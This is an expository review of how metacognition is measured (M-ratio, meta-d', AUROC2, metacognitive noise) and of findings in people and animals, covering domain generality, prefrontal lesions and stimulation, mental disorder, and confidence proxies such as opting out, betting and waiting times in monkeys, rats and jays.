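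Because every measure has some bias, Rahnev advises using more than one, preferably with biases in opposite directions. For example, if one group has a higher M-ratio than another but also gives higher confidence ratings, the difference could be an artefact, because M-ratio tends to favour confident people. Metacognitive noise tends to favour cautious people, so if it also indicates better metacognition in the confident group, metacognitive bias is an unlikely explanation. If the two measures disagree, we can't tell from these data whether the groups differ in metacognitive ability.

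The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question or situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do two groups with different accuracy differ in metacognitive efficiency? | M-ratio, checked with metacognitive noise |
| Whose confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC2 or meta-d' |
| Is there any metacognition when performance is close to chance? | AUROC2 or meta-d', checked with M-diff |
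| What is a person's efficiency across several difficulty levels? | Metacognitive noise or meta-uncertainty, fitted to all levels together |
| How informative is confidence on open-ended questions? | AUROC2 or meta-I, compared at similar accuracy |

M-diff is a useful check when accuracy is near chance because difficulty affects it in the opposite direction to AUROC2 and meta-d'. If both kinds of measure are higher in the same condition, a difference in accuracy is less likely to be the reason.

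## What the measures have found in people

Researchers have used the M-ratio to study whether metacognition is one general ability, whether it can fail while type 1 performance stays intact, and whether it is worse in people with mental disorders. Many older studies of these questions used measures that depend on type 1 performance, so some of their findings needed to be re-examined.

### One ability or several

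If metacognition is a single ability, people who are good at recognising their mistakes in a visual task should also be good at recognising them in a quiz. Most early studies found no significant correlation between different kinds of task, but each tested only 23 to 52 people.

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults on four tasks. Participants remembered which words had appeared together (episodic memory), answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots (visual perception), and did an executive task that combined attention with mental arithmetic. In the executive task, participants saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then chose between the correct answer, 14AN (the sum of the numbers followed by the letters), and a near miss such as 16AN. Every question had two possible answers,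 and participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

Each task had only 40 trials, far too few to estimate one person's M-ratio, so Mazancieux and colleagues extended Fleming's pooled method to estimate how M-ratios correlated between tasks across the whole group. All six correlations were positive, and for five of them the plausible range excluded zero. Shared type 1 ability cannot easily explain these correlations. The highest, 0.69, was between visual perception and general knowledge, although being good at one of those tasks did not predict being good at the other.

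The size of the correlations depends heavily on the method. Fitting each person separately gave an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.48 for the pooled method, and only two of the six correlations were significant. Noise in the individual estimates probably explains much of this gap, since the pooled method came closer to the true correlations in simulations with 40 trials. But the pooled estimates were imprecise too, and the plausible range for the highest one ran from 0.36 to 0.94.

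*Does age affect metacognition?* (Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues, 2025) used the pooled method and the same four domains with 443 people aged 18 to 79. Again the plausible range excluded zero for five of the six correlations, but the average correlation was lower, at 0.29.

| M-ratio correlation between | 2020, separate fits | 2020, pooled | 2025, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory and visual perception | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
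| Episodic memory and general knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Episodic memory and executive task | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Visual perception and general knowledge | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Visual perception and executive task | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| General knowledge and executive task | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The 2025 study also found that efficiency fell with age for episodic memory, rose for general knowledge and did not clearly change in the other two tasks. A single ability would not produce opposite trends, so at least part of metacognition seems to be specific to the task. Changes in type 1 performance probably don't explain these trends, because episodic memory got worse with age and the M-ratio tends to rise slightly when type 1 performance drops.

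The format of the type 1 task may also affect how strongly M-ratios correlate across tasks. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) reports three online experiments, each with about 95 people after exclusions. Participants judged the average size of circles in one task and remembered patterns of circles in the other. When both tasks offered a choice between two stimuli, the M-ratios correlated at 0.31. When the memory task showed one pattern and asked whether it was old or new, the correlation was 0.07, and when both tasks showed a single stimulus, it was 0.09. One possible reason is that people find it hard to judge their confidence that something was absent. However, the difference between 0.31 and 0.07 was significant only on a one-sided test.

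*Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* reports results from 473 people who did a perceptual task and a knowledge task. The correlation between the two tasks was 0.26 for d', 0.16 for meta-d' and only 0.09 for the M-ratio, which corrects meta-d' for type 1 performance. Some of the apparent overlap in metacognitive sensitivity may therefore have come from type 1 ability, although the M-ratio is also a noisier measure. People's confidence cut-offs were much more consistent across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.52, so someone who is confident in one task tends to be confident in another, whether or not they are good at recognising their mistakes.

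The most recent studies support a modest general component. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, used a preregistered analysis to compare metacognition in visual perception, episodic memory and two quizzes, one about nutrition and one about the global economy. Different domains shared up to 15–20% of the variance in metacognition, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. The lowest correlation was between the two quizzes, although they had the same format and similar accuracy. Lund and colleagues suggest this may be because people start with different beliefs about how much they know about each topic.

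A larger study, *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues, 2026), combined 10 tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well different sets of underlying abilities explain the correlations between tasks. The analysis found evidence for a weak general ability, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. The two quizzes should both belong to the cognitive module, so their low correlation is hard to reconcile with this grouping.

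Correlated M-ratios don't prove that people use the same process to monitor different tasks. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* raises the possibility that the 2020 correlations reflect response caution, which affects the M-ratio. Participants had unlimited time, and people who answer cautiously in one task may do so in all of them. The correlations could also arise because some people are better at noticing which questions are hard. The 2020 tasks mixed easy and hard items, and the correlation was highest between dots and general knowledge, the tasks in which Mazancieux and colleagues think difficulty is easiest to judge.

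Temporary states could also contribute to the correlation between domains. In Rahnev's data, over half of the variance in M-ratios came from differences that lasted only for a session. If someone does two tasks in the same session, as Lee's participants may have done, tiredness could lower both scores. Testing each domain on a different day would remove this effect, but it would also weaken any real correlation, because M-ratios vary so much from day to day.

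### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Researchers can also look for separate abilities by studying people with brain damage. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients who had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, with 11 patients who had temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Surgeons had removed brain tissue from both patient groups to treat tumours or epilepsy.

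Everyone did 200 trials of a dot task and 200 trials of a memory task, in which they chose which of two words had been on a list. A staircase procedure kept accuracy in the dot task about equal.

| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, dot task | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| M-ratio, dot task | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| M-ratio, memory task | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

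The patients with prefrontal damage judged the dots as accurately as the other participants and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was much less informative about which answers were right. This deficit appeared even with a measure that corrects for type 1 performance. Their M-ratio on the memory task was normal.

The main weakness is the small size of the group. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to a d' of about 0.8, and M-ratios from 200 trials at that level are noisy. The difference from the healthy group was clear (p = 0.001), but the difference from the temporal lobe group was borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Fleming and colleagues excluded one healthy participant whose meta-d' was negative, which slightly raised the healthy average. Several patients' lesions extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex, so the study can't show exactly which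 damage mattered.

Partial damage to one shared system could also explain the normal memory score. If rating confidence is harder for dots than for words, the damage might show up only in the dot task. Patients with the opposite pattern, impaired for memory but not for vision, would be much stronger evidence for two separate systems.

### Magnetic stimulation

Researchers can also briefly interfere with a healthy brain. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the cortex. One version, continuous theta-burst stimulation, delivers rapid bursts for 20 to 40 seconds and probably suppresses activity in the area for up to 20 minutes. Participants can therefore do the task after the stimulation ends, without the noise and twitching it causes.

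In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used this method to stimulate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper sides of the frontal lobes, in 20 people. A square and a diamond flashed for 33 milliseconds, and participants reported which was on the left and whether they had seen them clearly. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%. Real stimulation reduced metacognitive sensitivity, but sham stimulation did not.

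In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017), Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. They first tested 90 people, stimulating different areas in different groups with the top of the head as a control, and found no impairment. They also found none in a second experiment, in which each participant received both prefrontal and control stimulation.

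The disagreement is partly about which data to keep. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a type 1 or type 2 hit or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, because such rates make meta-d' unstable. When they included these people, they found a significant impairment. The same rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 participants in the original study.

This exclusion rule is reasonable for Bor's blocks of 300 trials. But together with other exclusions, it left only 12 people in the group stimulated on both sides of the prefrontal cortex and 12 in the control group. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the original researchers later criticised the replication, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) rejected their criticisms in *Response to Ruby et al*.

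Later results are also mixed. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, found no effect in the original task. But prefrontal stimulation reduced metacognitive efficiency in a new task with illusory figures, whose edges viewers see although they are not there. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex has a causal role in judgments about faces. Some reviews nevertheless describe the matter as settled. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) cites stimulation studies as causal evidence that disrupting this area impairs metacognition and spares type 1 performance. The effect may be real for some tasks, but it has not replicated reliably in the original one.

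### Brain structure

Fleming and colleagues' 2010 staircase study also included brain scans. People with a higher AUROC2 tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex. The staircase had removed most differences in accuracy, so they could not explain this correlation. Differences in how much each person's staircase varied could still have affected it.

The finding reappeared in 2013, when McCurdy and colleagues studied 34 people using a corrected measure, the M-ratio. In a visual task, the M-ratio was related to grey matter volume in the anterior prefrontal cortex. In a memory task, it was related to volume in the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain. *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure* extended this work with scans that measure properties of the tissue, such as how much myelin it contains, instead of only its volume.

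Studies of patients have had conflicting results on whether metacognition is related to the amount of grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex. A review by Hohendorf and Bauer (2023), *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, describes one study of people with substance use disorder, in which those with less grey matter there had worse metacognition. Another study, of people with psychosis, found no such relation.

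Small samples make both the positive and the negative results hard to interpret. With 34 people, a correlation must be at least 0.34 to be significant. Because M-ratios are unstable from day to day, even a true correlation of 0.5 would typically appear weaker than 0.34, so a study of this size would miss it more than half the time. Studies that did detect it would, on average, overestimate it. The link with brain structure has still been found after correcting for type 1 performance, but only in samples too small to show how strong it is.

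### Mental disorder

People with psychosis often do worse than others on memory and perception tasks, which lowers their scores on uncorrected measures. To reduce this problem, Hohendorf and Bauer included only studies in which patients and controls had similar type 1 performance.

A meta-analysis of 20 studies expressed differences in metacognitive sensitivity as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Across 12 studies of psychosis or related symptoms, sensitivity was 0.53 standard deviations lower than in controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Across the eight studies of compulsivity, addiction and unexplained memory problems, it was 0.24 standard deviations lower, but the confidence interval included zero.

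The figure for psychosis is probably too high. Only six of the 12 studies used the M-ratio or M-diff. The other six used uncorrected measures such as AUROC2 or the number of high-confidence errors, and in five of those the researchers had not adjusted the task to equalise performance. They had found no significant difference in accuracy, but in a small sample that is weak evidence of equality. In the study that counted high-confidence errors, with 23 patients and 29 controls, the patients could have been half a standard deviation worse at the type 1 task without the difference being significant.

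An earlier meta-analysis by Rouy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It found a metacognitive deficit of 0.57 standard deviations in people with schizophrenia and related disorders, but the deficit was substantially smaller in studies that actively matched type 1 performance. Poorer type 1 performance therefore seems to explain part of the apparent impairment.

Matching performance can also hide a real deficit. If patients' attention lapses more often, their staircases will probably vary more, which would inflate their scores.

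No studies of anxiety or depression met the criteria for the meta-analysis. Hohendorf and Bauer do describe a study of the general population by Rouault, Seow and colleagues, in which metacognitive efficiency was lower in people with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts but higher in people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. A later study, *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, held accuracy near 71% in both a perception task and a memory task. Both groups of symptoms were associated with people's overall confidence. Someone with depression may therefore be too confident or not confident enough overall and still be as good as anyone else at telling which of their answers are wrong.

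## Measuring metacognition in animals

An experimenter can calculate a monkey's d' as easily as a person's, because a monkey can learn to choose between two patches on a screen. The type 2 task is harder, because nobody can ask a monkey how sure it is. Researchers instead use a confidence proxy, behaviour that stands in for a confidence report. They set up the task so that the animal gets the most reward by acting differently when its answer is probably wrong, then check whether it acts that way.

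Four kinds of behaviour are common, and each leaves a different gap in the data.

| Behaviour | What counts as high confidence | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of a trial | Taking the test | Answers on declined trials |
| Betting on an answer | A large bet | Usually, more than two confidence levels |
| Waiting for a delayed reward | A long wait | Full waiting times on most correct trials |
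| Seeking information | Answering without looking first | The answer the animal would have given before looking |

### Opting out

In an opt-out task, the animal can take a test for a chance at a larger reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) used this method with two monkeys. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick the same image out of four. At the end of the wait, before the four images appeared, the monkey could take the test and earn a favourite food if it was right, or decline and get a less desirable food for certain. On a third of trials, it had to take the test. Griffin discusses this matching task in *Animals know more than we used to think*.

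If the guaranteed food is worth a fraction v of the favourite food, the monkey does better by taking the test whenever its chance of being right is above v. A monkey that can tell when it has forgotten the image should decline the test on those trials.

Because declined trials have no type 1 answer, the experimenter can count the type 2 hits (tests taken and passed) and false alarms (tests taken and failed), but not the misses or correct rejections. The forced trials partly make up for this. If the monkey declined at random, it would be equally accurate on chosen and forced tests. According to Hampton's later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take.

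The forced trials can even be used to reconstruct the missing half of the table. Let a be the share of choice trials on which the animal takes the test. If the forced trials are a fair sample of all trials, then

accuracy when forced = a × accuracy when chosen + (1 − a) × accuracy on declined trials

The only unknown is how accurate the animal would have been on the trials it declined. Suppose the ideal observer with a d' of 2 takes the test whenever its evidence is more than 1 unit from the criterion. It takes 52% of tests and passes 96% of them, compared with 84% when it is forced to take every test. It would therefore have passed about 72% of the tests it declined. This gives the same table and the same AUROC2 of 0.73 as if it had rated its confidence in every answer.

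This calculation assumes that the animal tries equally hard when forced to take the test. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, raise the related problem that an animal may opt out when its attention or motivation is low. It would then do better on chosen tests than on forced ones because it noticed that it was tired, not because it knew whether it remembered the image.

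Hampton tested this by manipulating memory directly. When a trial began without an image to remember, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer waits. Tiredness cannot easily explain either result, since the experimenter decided which trials had no image and how long each wait lasted.

A recent study shows how important forced trials are. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) hid a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups. The jay could lift one red cup or a blue cup that always hid its second favourite food. The experimenter moved the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard trials. Seven jays completed the study, with about 44 trials of each kind.

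| Jay | Opted out, easy | Opted out, hard | Accuracy when it tried, easy | Accuracy when it tried, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Dolcinea | 7% | 73% | 95% | 83% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 76% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 88% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 90% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 85% | 40% |

Jaylo, Dolcinea and Poe opted out of most hard trials and did well on the rest, which would be expected if they declined the trials on which they had lost track of the food. But every trial offered the blue cup, so nobody knows how they would have done if forced to choose a red one. They may have been better at following the cups and also more cautious. The samples are also small. Dolcinea's 83% is 10 correct choices out of 12.

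*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) lists an invertebrate, the honeybee, among the species with some evidence of metacognition from opt-out tasks, citing work by Perry and Barron. Either bees can monitor their own uncertainty, or animals can pass the test in a simpler way.

### Betting and seeking information

When an animal bets after answering, every trial has both an answer and a bet, so the trials fill the whole type 2 table. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace introduced this method for monkeys. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes their memory task, in which a rhesus monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, the monkey touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the low-confidence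 icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

With only two icons, however, measures such as AUROC2 depend on how willing the animal is to bet. Experimenters can adjust the rewards to get a useful mix of large and small bets, but as Lak and colleagues point out, the best rewards depend on how much the animal values each outcome, which experimenters don't know.

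Information-seeking tasks need much less training. In the tubes task, which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, and the animal sees where it goes on only some trials. The animal can then choose a tube straight away or first bend down and look through them. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas looked more often when they had not seen the food hidden. Rhesus monkeys did the same, but results for capuchin monkeys were mixed.

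Looking can be treated as a sign of low confidence, but it also affects the answer. If an ape looks and then chooses correctly, its choice doesn't show what it knew beforehand. Researchers therefore compare looking with what the animal had the chance to see rather than with the accuracy of its answers, so the results don't provide a type 2 table or an M-ratio.

The animal might also just search until it sees food, and stop sooner when it already knows where to look. Two results from apes count against this. When an experimenter shook the tube containing the food so that it rattled, apes that could use the sound to find food looked less often. When looking took more effort, apes cut back on unnecessary looks but still looked when they had not seen the food being hidden. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* proposes a stricter test of whether an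 animal looks where it would find the particular information it lacks.

### How long a rat will wait

How long a rat is willing to wait gives a graded measure of its confidence. Adam Kepecs and colleagues let rats abandon a trial and start another, which showed only whether a rat stayed or left. Lak and colleagues, including Kepecs, later measured how long rats were willing to stay.

Ten rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to the left or right port (an opening for the snout), depending on which odour was stronger. If the rat chose correctly, water arrived after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat eventually left to start a new trial. The water usually arrived before the rat gave up, so the experimenters withheld it on 10–15% of correct trials, called catch trials, to see how long the rat would wait.

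An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would make 159 errors in 1,000 trials and answer 841 correctly. About 100 of the correct trials would be catch trials, so the experimenter would have full waiting times for all the errors but only about an eighth of the correct answers. Because the catch trials are a random sample of correct trials, this makes the estimate of AUROC2 less precise but doesn't bias it.

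Lak and colleagues also worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. As time passes without water, it becomes more likely that the answer was wrong. The rat should leave when its expected rate of reward from staying falls below the rate it could earn by moving on. If C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, τ the average delay in an exponential distribution and κ the reward rate from moving on, then

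waiting time = τ × ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − κτ) / κτ ]

If τ is 1.5 seconds and moving on yields one reward every 10 seconds, a rat that is 60% confident should wait 3.2 seconds and a rat that is 90% confident should wait 5.9 seconds. Because waiting time always increases with confidence in this model, ranking trials by waiting time is the same as ranking them by confidence.

The rats behaved much as the model predicted. Their accuracy rose from chance for the shortest waits to nearly perfect for the longest. When the mixture was easier, they waited longer after correct answers and less time after errors, which is the folded-X pattern.

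But waiting time doesn't depend only on confidence. To fit the full range of waits, Lak and colleagues had to assume that rats misjudge elapsed time, with larger errors for longer waits. In 7 of the 10 rats, waits also depended on whether the previous answer was correct. Both effects would lower AUROC2 without making the rat any worse at judging its own answers.

Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps predict rewards, in four rats. The rats chose as accurately as before and their average wait was unchanged, but they waited less than before after correct answers and longer after errors, so waiting time predicted accuracy less well. The area under the type 2 ROC fell, and a harder type 1 task cannot explain the drop because accuracy had not changed. In three other rats, the drug missed the target area and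 did not affect accuracy or waiting.

Masset, Ott and colleagues report in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carry a confidence signal that is not tied to one sense or one behaviour. The drug is therefore less likely to have disrupted only a habit specific to the odour task.

### M-ratios for macaques

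A few researchers have calculated M-ratios for monkeys. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested four macaques for 20 days each on perception and memory. In the perception task, the monkey chose the picture with the higher or lower resolution. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video, then chose which of two frames had come first. In both tasks, the monkey had to keep its hand on its choice for an unpredictable time to get a reward.

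Cai and colleagues counted a trial as high confidence if the monkey waited for the required time and as low confidence if it gave up earlier. This provides the counts for the type 2 table but discards much of the detail in the waiting times. Because the required time varied, two equally confident trials could end up in different categories, which probably makes the M-ratios too low.

All four monkeys were more accurate on high-confidence trials in both tasks. To check whether the monkeys' metacognitive scores were better than chance, Cai and colleagues shuffled each monkey's confidence levels among its trials thousands of times and recalculated its scores. In the perception task, the monkeys' real M-ratios were at the 94th to 99th percentile of the shuffled ones. In the memory task, they were only at the 79th to 86th percentile, so no single monkey's M-ratio was clearly above chance. Phi,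 which makes fewer assumptions, was at the 97th percentile or higher for every monkey in the memory task.

Cai and colleagues also report that each monkey's M-ratio was significantly above zero. This is weaker evidence if they used the group version of Fleming's pooled method, because that version can only produce positive M-ratios.

Two of the monkeys then did the perception task while receiving magnetic stimulation to area 46d, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A single pulse came 100 milliseconds after either the pictures appeared or the monkey chose. Compared with sham stimulation, the early pulse lowered metacognitive efficiency in both monkeys (p = 0.002 and 0.013), but the late pulse had no significant effect. Neither pulse changed accuracy, reaction time or average waiting time. After the early pulse, the monkeys gave up on more correct answers.

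A staircase adjusted the task's difficulty to keep accuracy at about 82%, and the resulting mix of difficulties may have inflated all the scores. This inflation is unlikely to explain the effect of the pulse, because difficulty did not differ significantly between real and sham stimulation. The small amount of data is a greater concern. Only two monkeys took part, and the reported statistics imply that each monkey's daily score in each condition came from about 60 trials. A similar effect in people has not replicated reliably, so the effect in monkeys needs testing in more animals.

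Cai and colleagues also conclude that metacognition in macaques is specific to each domain. Across 80 pairs of daily scores, accuracy in perception and memory correlated at 0.27, but the M-ratios correlated at only 0.11, which was not significant. M-ratios are noisy in macaques, as they are in people, so this low correlation is weak evidence for separate abilities.

An earlier study, *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019), used response speed as an even simpler proxy for confidence. Kwok and colleagues tested memory for positions on a screen in three monkeys with damage to the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, three with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and seven without damage. The monkeys did nothing to indicate their confidence, so the researchers counted the faster half of each monkey's answers as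 high confidence and the slower half as low confidence.

Neither kind of damage impaired memory. But monkeys with dorsolateral damage had lower M-ratios in a version of the task that placed high demands on spatial memory, and two other measures showed the same effect. Orbitofrontal damage had no such effect, although silencing that area in rats had made waiting times less informative. The difference could be due to the species, the task or the proxy for confidence. A rat deciding how long to wait must weigh a future reward, which the orbitofrontal cortex helps to predict, whereas a monkey's reaction time requires no decision about reward.

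Reaction time is also the weakest of the proxies described here. In many tasks, slow answers tend to be wrong because weak evidence takes longer to produce a decision, whether or not the animal monitors its own decisions. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time reflected confidence much more faithfully than reaction time did in rats. The M-ratios from Kwok and colleagues therefore measure how well the monkeys' speed predicts their accuracy, but don't show that the monkeys could use this information.

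### Learned responses to stimuli

A high score on any of these tasks shows that the animal's behaviour tracks its accuracy, but does not show how the animal does this. Hampton distinguishes private cues, which only the animal has access to, from public cues, which an onlooker could use just as well. For example, a monkey uses a private cue if it declines a test because it cannot recall the image, and a public cue if it declines because the two patches look very similar.

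In the first study of animal metacognition, published in 1995, David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and another after any lower tone. When they added a third paddle for opting out, the dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest to classify. But those tones had also earned it the fewest rewards. It may have learned to press the third paddle after tones of roughly that pitch, as it had learned to press the first at 2,100 Hz, without judging its own uncertainty.

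One control is to delay the feedback. Smith and colleagues gave monkeys all their rewards and penalties at the end of a set of trials, which makes it hard for them to learn that a particular stimulus leads to failure.

Another way to test for metacognition is to change the task. If a monkey has learned only to avoid certain stimuli, it should have to start learning again when the stimuli are new. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys continued to bet sensibly when they moved from a perceptual task to a memory task. *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown) reports similar transfer for opting out, and *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) uses several such tests of generalisation.

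Memory tasks can also hide a trial's difficulty from the animal. In a 1998 study by Smith and colleagues, monkeys saw four shapes in a row and then either judged whether a test shape had been among them or declined the trial. They remembered the middle shapes worst and declined most often when the test shape had come from the middle of the list, although nothing about the shape itself revealed its position in the list.

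Waiting times provide evidence of metacognition without requiring a new task. Lak and colleagues' rats waited longer after a correct choice than after an error on the same odour mixture. A rat that had only learned which mixtures were hard would wait equally long in both cases.

Subias and colleagues conclude that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the results from primates. They add that using public cues doesn't rule out metacognition, because people also rely on such cues when they judge their own knowledge.

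### Competition between responses

In many experiments the opt-out button is available at the same time as the test. When the animal knows the answer, it responds immediately. When it doesn't, no answer comes to mind strongly, so it has more time to press the opt-out button. The animal would then opt out more often on hard trials without assessing its own uncertainty. The same account can explain why an ape grabs the tube without looking first when it knows where the food is.

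Researchers can rule this out by separating the two responses in time. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the four images, and Kornell's monkeys placed their bets after answering. Subias and colleagues report that apes, macaques and even capuchins have expressed confidence accurately in experiments like these.

In the tubes task, researchers can vary the reward to test whether the urge to grab food competes with looking. If it does, better food should strengthen the urge and reduce looking. In Call's experiment, apes looked more often when the food was better, even when they already knew where it was. This contradicts the competition account, although Subias and colleagues note that apes may simply enjoy looking at food.

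The order of the two responses also affects what the experiment measures. An animal that chooses before the test can judge only whether it remembers, not whether a particular answer is right, so its choice is not strictly a type 2 judgment. An animal that bets after the test judges an actual answer, but by then it has more cues to use.

### Reaction time as a cue

One of those cues is how long the answer took. Kornell and colleagues found that slow answers were more often wrong and more often followed by small bets. A monkey could therefore follow the rule "bet low after a slow answer", and the rule would carry over to new tasks because slow answers are more often wrong there too. Transfer is good evidence against learned responses to stimuli, but it does not rule out this explanation.

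Baker, one of the monkeys in Smith's 1998 memory experiment, may have followed a similar rule. Baker was very accurate at recognising that a shape had not been in the list, yet declined those tests most often. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these trials. If so, Baker probably based its choices on reaction time even where reaction time predicted accuracy poorly.

Animals that choose before the test cannot use this cue, because they have not answered yet. Cai and colleagues instead checked whether their monkeys used it. Faster answers were more often correct, so reaction time could have been a useful cue, but it was not correlated with waiting time when the monkeys did the tasks normally. After the early pulse to area 46d, the monkeys waited longer after faster answers (a correlation of −0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys relied on reaction time when they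 could no longer monitor their decisions as well. This explanation is tentative because the change was only modestly significant (p = 0.025), but the absence of a correlation in normal conditions shows that waiting time did not simply reflect reaction time.

### Risk, and knowing that one is uncertain

Peter Carruthers and David Williams accept that animals respond to something internal, but deny that this requires metacognition. On their account, the animal judges how risky each option is, or feels anxious or curious, and acts on that. A difficult choice may make a monkey uneasy, and the large bet will then seem less attractive. The monkey doesn't need to think about its own knowledge.

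The explanation that an animal is responding to unease is harder to test than the others because it usually predicts the same behaviour as metacognition. If the animal feels uneasy whenever its evidence is weak, delayed feedback, new stimuli and separate bets would not change the outcome. Part of the dispute is therefore about what should count as metacognition.

Researchers often distinguish procedural from declarative metacognition. Procedural metacognition consists of feelings of confidence, doubt or knowing that guide behaviour without the animal needing a concept of knowledge. Declarative metacognition requires such concepts because it involves representing oneself as knowing or believing something. Children of two or three seek information they lack and opt out of uncertain choices. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* classes this behaviour, and similar behaviour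 in other primates, as procedural.

Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey with weak evidence is uncertain in the sense that its evidence doesn't settle the question, and this may make it hesitate, opt out or give up waiting. To know that it is uncertain, the monkey would also need a state that is about the uncertainty, and none of these behaviours clearly shows that it has one.

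Brain studies suggest that confidence involves a step beyond the evidence behind the answer. Both the drug in rats and the pulse in monkeys disrupted the link between waiting and accuracy but left accuracy itself intact. If waiting reflected only the strength of the evidence, the link should have stayed intact too. Subias and colleagues regard results of this kind as support for procedural metacognition in macaques. The results don't show declarative metacognition, because the additional step could be the one that turns evidence into a feeling of risk.

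*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested the risk account by giving people a version of the monkeys' gambling task. If people can do the task without metacognition, monkeys might be able to as well. Nicholson and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

Participants chose the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches, then picked a triangle or a circle. With the triangle, they won 30 points if their answer was right and lost 30 if it was wrong; with the circle, they won or lost 10. The instructions never mentioned confidence. In a second task with the same points, participants answered the question "Are you confident?" with yes or no.

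The argument assumes that metacognition uses the same mental resources as mindreading, the ability to understand what others think and feel. If so, anything that impairs mindreading should lower scores on tasks that require metacognition. Nicholson and colleagues compared 25 autistic children and adolescents, who tend to find mindreading harder, with 25 who were not autistic. They also tested 160 adults, half of whom had to identify emotions in recorded voices while doing the task.

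| Average meta-d' | Gambling task | Confidence question |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic children and adolescents | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Adults doing one task | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Adults also identifying emotions | 1.33 | 1.13 |

M-ratios were also significantly lower in the autistic group and in the distracted adults when participants answered the confidence question, but not when they gambled. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that the gambling task doesn't require people to represent their own mental states.

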